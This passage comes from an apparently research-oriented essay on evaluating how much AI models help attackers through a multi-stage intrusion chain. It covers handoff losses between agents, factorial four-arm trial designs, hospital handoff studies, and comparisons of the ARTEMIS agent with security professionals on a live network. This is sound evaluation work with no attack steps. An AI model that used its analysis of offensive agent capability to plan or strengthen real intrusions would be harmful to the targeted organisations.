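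| Condition | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.96 | 1.30 |
| Chain of eight agents passing notes | 3.77 | 1.94 |
| One agent with its full history | 4.41 | 2.52 |
| Designer's note | 4.96 | 4.61 |

The chain of GPT-6.1 Sol agents scored 1.19 points less than an agent with the designer's note. The single agent, which handed nothing over, scored 0.55 points less than the agent with the note because it had not worked out all the rules, so only the remaining 0.64 points were lost in the handoffs. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, handoffs account for less than a quarter of the gap. Someone who compared the chain only with an agent given a reference input would have attributed the whole gap to handoffs. This is another reason to apply the test only to attempts in which the earlier stage has succeeded.

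Liu then examined the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, an average of 2.59 points. Writing each note from the previous note accounted for 1.82 points of this loss, and fitting the full record into 300 characters accounted for 0.82. Changing the agent caused no measurable loss as long as the new one received the full record. An AI system might therefore help a group of attackers just by keeping complete records that each specialist can consult. However, the worlds are artificial, and every agent did the same kind of work, so none of the handoffs were between different skills.

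An agent that keeps its full working record is also an imperfect standard, because models make more mistakes as the record grows. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had a small open model keep a running balance through a long list of transactions. Its error rate per transaction rose from about 3% at the start to about 71% once the record passed 36,000 tokens. Splitting the list among fresh agents, each of which handled five transactions and wrote a note for the next, gave better results at all three lengths tested. To measure what the notes lost, they ran the same five transactions from a note and from the full record, then corrected for the errors caused by the record's length. They express the loss as a logarithm, so losses at successive handoffs can be added together.

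Information lost at a handoff may not lower the success rate, because the receiver can sometimes recover it with extra work. *Handoff Debt* (2026) describes tests in which one coding agent took over another's unfinished software task. Successors given only the code often had to rediscover what the first agent had learned, and they used many more actions and tokens than successors also given notes or a log. Evaluators should therefore record the receiver's time and cost. They should also avoid crediting the receiver with work it inherited. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) does this by scoring the receiving model relative to the progress it inherits.

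Another method uses logs from a single run. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a coordinating agent delegates coding to another agent. The benchmark's analysis sorts lost or misused details into three kinds: those the coordinator never obtained, those it had but did not pass on, and those the coder received but used wrongly. Only the second kind is handoff loss, and it affected 29 of 292 builds. In compliance-review tasks, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Some of that gap may exist because harder tasks have more details to lose. Only a rerun with the missing details restored could show how much of the gap the handoff loss caused.

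### Four arms

A reference input shows how much a handoff loses. Evaluators can also vary where attackers have AI, to find out how much of AI's total contribution comes from handoffs. Medical researchers do something similar in factorial trials, which test two treatments by giving patients neither, one, the other or both. The same design gives four arms for the example chain. The results below are calculated from the invented success rates used earlier to find the bottleneck.

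| Arm | All four stages | All three handoffs | Whole chain | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.6% | 7% | 0.25% | |
| AI within stages only | 18.2% | 7% | 1.28% | 5 times |
| AI at handoffs only | 3.6% | 28% | 1.01% | 4 times |
| AI at both | 18.2% | 28% | 5.10% | 20 times |

AI within stages adds 1.02 percentage points and AI at handoffs adds 0.76, for a total of 1.78. Yet AI at both adds 4.85 points. The extra 3.07 points look like synergy, as if the two kinds of help strengthened each other. On a ratio scale there is no synergy, because 5 times 4 is 20. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the two definitions of interaction, which in this case are:

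additive interaction = p(both) − p(stages only) − p(handoffs only) + p(no AI) = 3.07 points

multiplicative interaction = [p(both) × p(no AI)] / [p(stages only) × p(handoffs only)] = 1

A value of 0 on the first measure, or 1 on the second, means that the two kinds of help act independently. The second measure matches the logarithmic scale used earlier, on which the handoffs received 46% of the credit.

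Both descriptions are correct. As in Kremer's O-ring model, help at one step adds more percentage points to the attack's success rate when the other steps go well. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, recommends differences in rates for public health decisions and a multiplicative model for studying causes that act in stages. Similarly, someone deciding whether to release a model would use differences to see how many more attacks would succeed, while someone looking for the source of the help would use logarithms. Evaluators should choose the scale before they see results, since interactions tend to be rarer on ratio scales than on difference scales (*When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?*).

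The multiplicative interaction is 1 in the example only because AI at one step has no effect on any other, and a real trial might give a different value. If the arm with AI at both handoffs and stages completed 8% of chains instead of 5.1%, the interaction would be about 1.6. AI would then help more at handoffs when it had also done the work on either side, perhaps because it retained details that a human specialist would have left out.

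### I-PASS

Researchers have changed handoffs in hospitals and measured the final outcomes. At the end of a shift, one doctor passes each patient's care to another, and information can get lost. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) evaluates I-PASS, which gave junior doctors at nine hospitals a standard structure for these conversations and notes, with training and feedback. Researchers counted errors across 10,740 admissions, for six months before the program and six months after, at the same time of year.

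Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Harm not caused by errors, which better handoffs shouldn't affect, barely changed (3.0 before and 2.8 after). Handoff conversations took about as long as before but covered more of the important information. In the four-arm design, this is the comparison between the arm with help only at handoffs and the arm with no help.

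The main weakness is that the analysis compared each hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed to the drop in errors. The two hospitals with the highest initial error rates accounted for 237 of the 368 errors in that drop, and unusually high rates often fall by themselves. Without those two, the error rate fell by about 13%. The nurses who searched the records for errors also knew which period they were in, though the doctors who classified the errors did not. Because the training covered teamwork in general, it may also have improved care between handoffs. Randomly assigning some hospitals to start later, and comparing them with the early starters over the same months, would have been more convincing.

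Better handoffs don't always produce measurably better outcomes. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that eight of nine measured elements of handoff quality were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. Poor handoffs may not have been causing those problems, or the complications may have been too rare for the study to detect a difference.

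### What can spoil these designs

Evaluators may not be able to confine AI help to the parts of the chain where they allow it. Suppose people in the stages-only arm use the model during the intrusion to ask what they will need for the machinery. Their last handoff then succeeds 50% of the time, as if they had AI there, and they complete 3.2% of chains instead of 1.3%. Adding AI at the handoffs would then seem to multiply success by 1.6, when the true factor is 4. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that participants may also use commercial AI after hours or encounter it in search engines. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers need to observe participants directly. Observers would catch the use of forbidden tools, but they can't see what someone remembers from an earlier conversation with a model.

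People also carry knowledge from one stage to the next. Someone who has broken into a network already knows a good deal about it, so a written briefing adds little. If they repeat the later stage with a different input, they also benefit from practice. Evaluators could instead use different people for each stage and randomly assign who gets the reference input. But members of a real group can talk to each other, so an experiment that allows only a written note may make handoffs harder than they really are and exaggerate how much AI could help.

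A bigger obstacle is that attempts rarely complete the whole chain. By the sample-size formula used for laboratory trials, detecting the fourfold gain from AI at handoffs would take about 1,700 attempts in each arm. Showing that the two kinds of help reinforce each other by a factor of two would take nearly 10,000. Evaluators could avoid most of that work by starting from stored outputs of real intrusions and testing only the last handoff and the physical stage. AI at the handoff alone would raise success on that part from 6% to 15%, and detecting that increase would take about 180 attempts per arm. The stored outputs should include untidy ones that passed the exit milestone, because using only perfect outputs would make every run a reference-input run.

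Simulations can accidentally remove the difficulty from a handoff. If the same engineers build the office network and the industrial process, they may use matching names and file formats on both sides, and access may never expire. Nearly every attempt would then pass the handoff with or without AI, so AI would appear to add nothing there. Before drawing that conclusion, evaluators could ask specialists who have investigated real incidents whether the material crossing the boundary looks realistic.

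### Comparison arms for autonomous agents

When an AI agent runs the whole chain, removing the model leaves nobody to attempt it, so evaluators must decide what the no-AI arm should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that studies state the AI system, the alternative they compare it with, the outcome and the population, instead of using the general label "uplift study". For an autonomous agent, the alternative could be skilled people or the same tools without the model.

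Lin and colleagues had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. One version of the agent ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals. The study's summary compares a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59. The best professionals were more likely to use one vulnerability to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. This difference matters for an attack chain, but a total score doesn't show it.

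The comparison was more realistic than most, but it had too few participants for statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and approved actions they would normally have blocked. A comparison with professionals can show whether an agent could replace them. To measure what AI adds, evaluators would also have to make sure the professionals did not use it.

In the other kind of arm, a fixed script runs the same programs in a set order and passes each result to the next. The difference between the script's performance and the agent's then shows what the model's decisions contribute. In the university test, the weaker agents mostly reported the kinds of problems that automated scanners find, so a script might have matched much of their work. Evaluators should use the best script they can write, because a poor one would exaggerate the model's contribution.

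The software around the model also needs to stay the same. On standalone Cybench tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 48.6% of the time in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in a simpler agent called CyAgent. On the live network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. The surrounding software seems to matter much more when the work is long and connected, though CyAgent also stopped within two hours while ARTEMIS ran for the full ten.

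An autonomous agent could be tested in four arms, with the model handling the stages, the handoffs, both or neither, and scripts doing the rest. Evaluators can wipe an agent's memory between stages, block the model at chosen points and repeat the run thousands of times, none of which is possible with human teams. The scripts that replace the model within stages would still need to succeed some of the time, because a success rate of zero would make the ratios meaningless.

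How much an agent appears to help can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose an agent completes 5% of attempts at the example chain, a team of specialists also completes 5%, and a script completes 0.1%. The agent adds nothing to the specialists' success rate, though it may save them time and money. It succeeds 50 times as often as the script. For a novice who could neither do the work nor recruit the specialists, the agent provides almost all of the 5% success rate.
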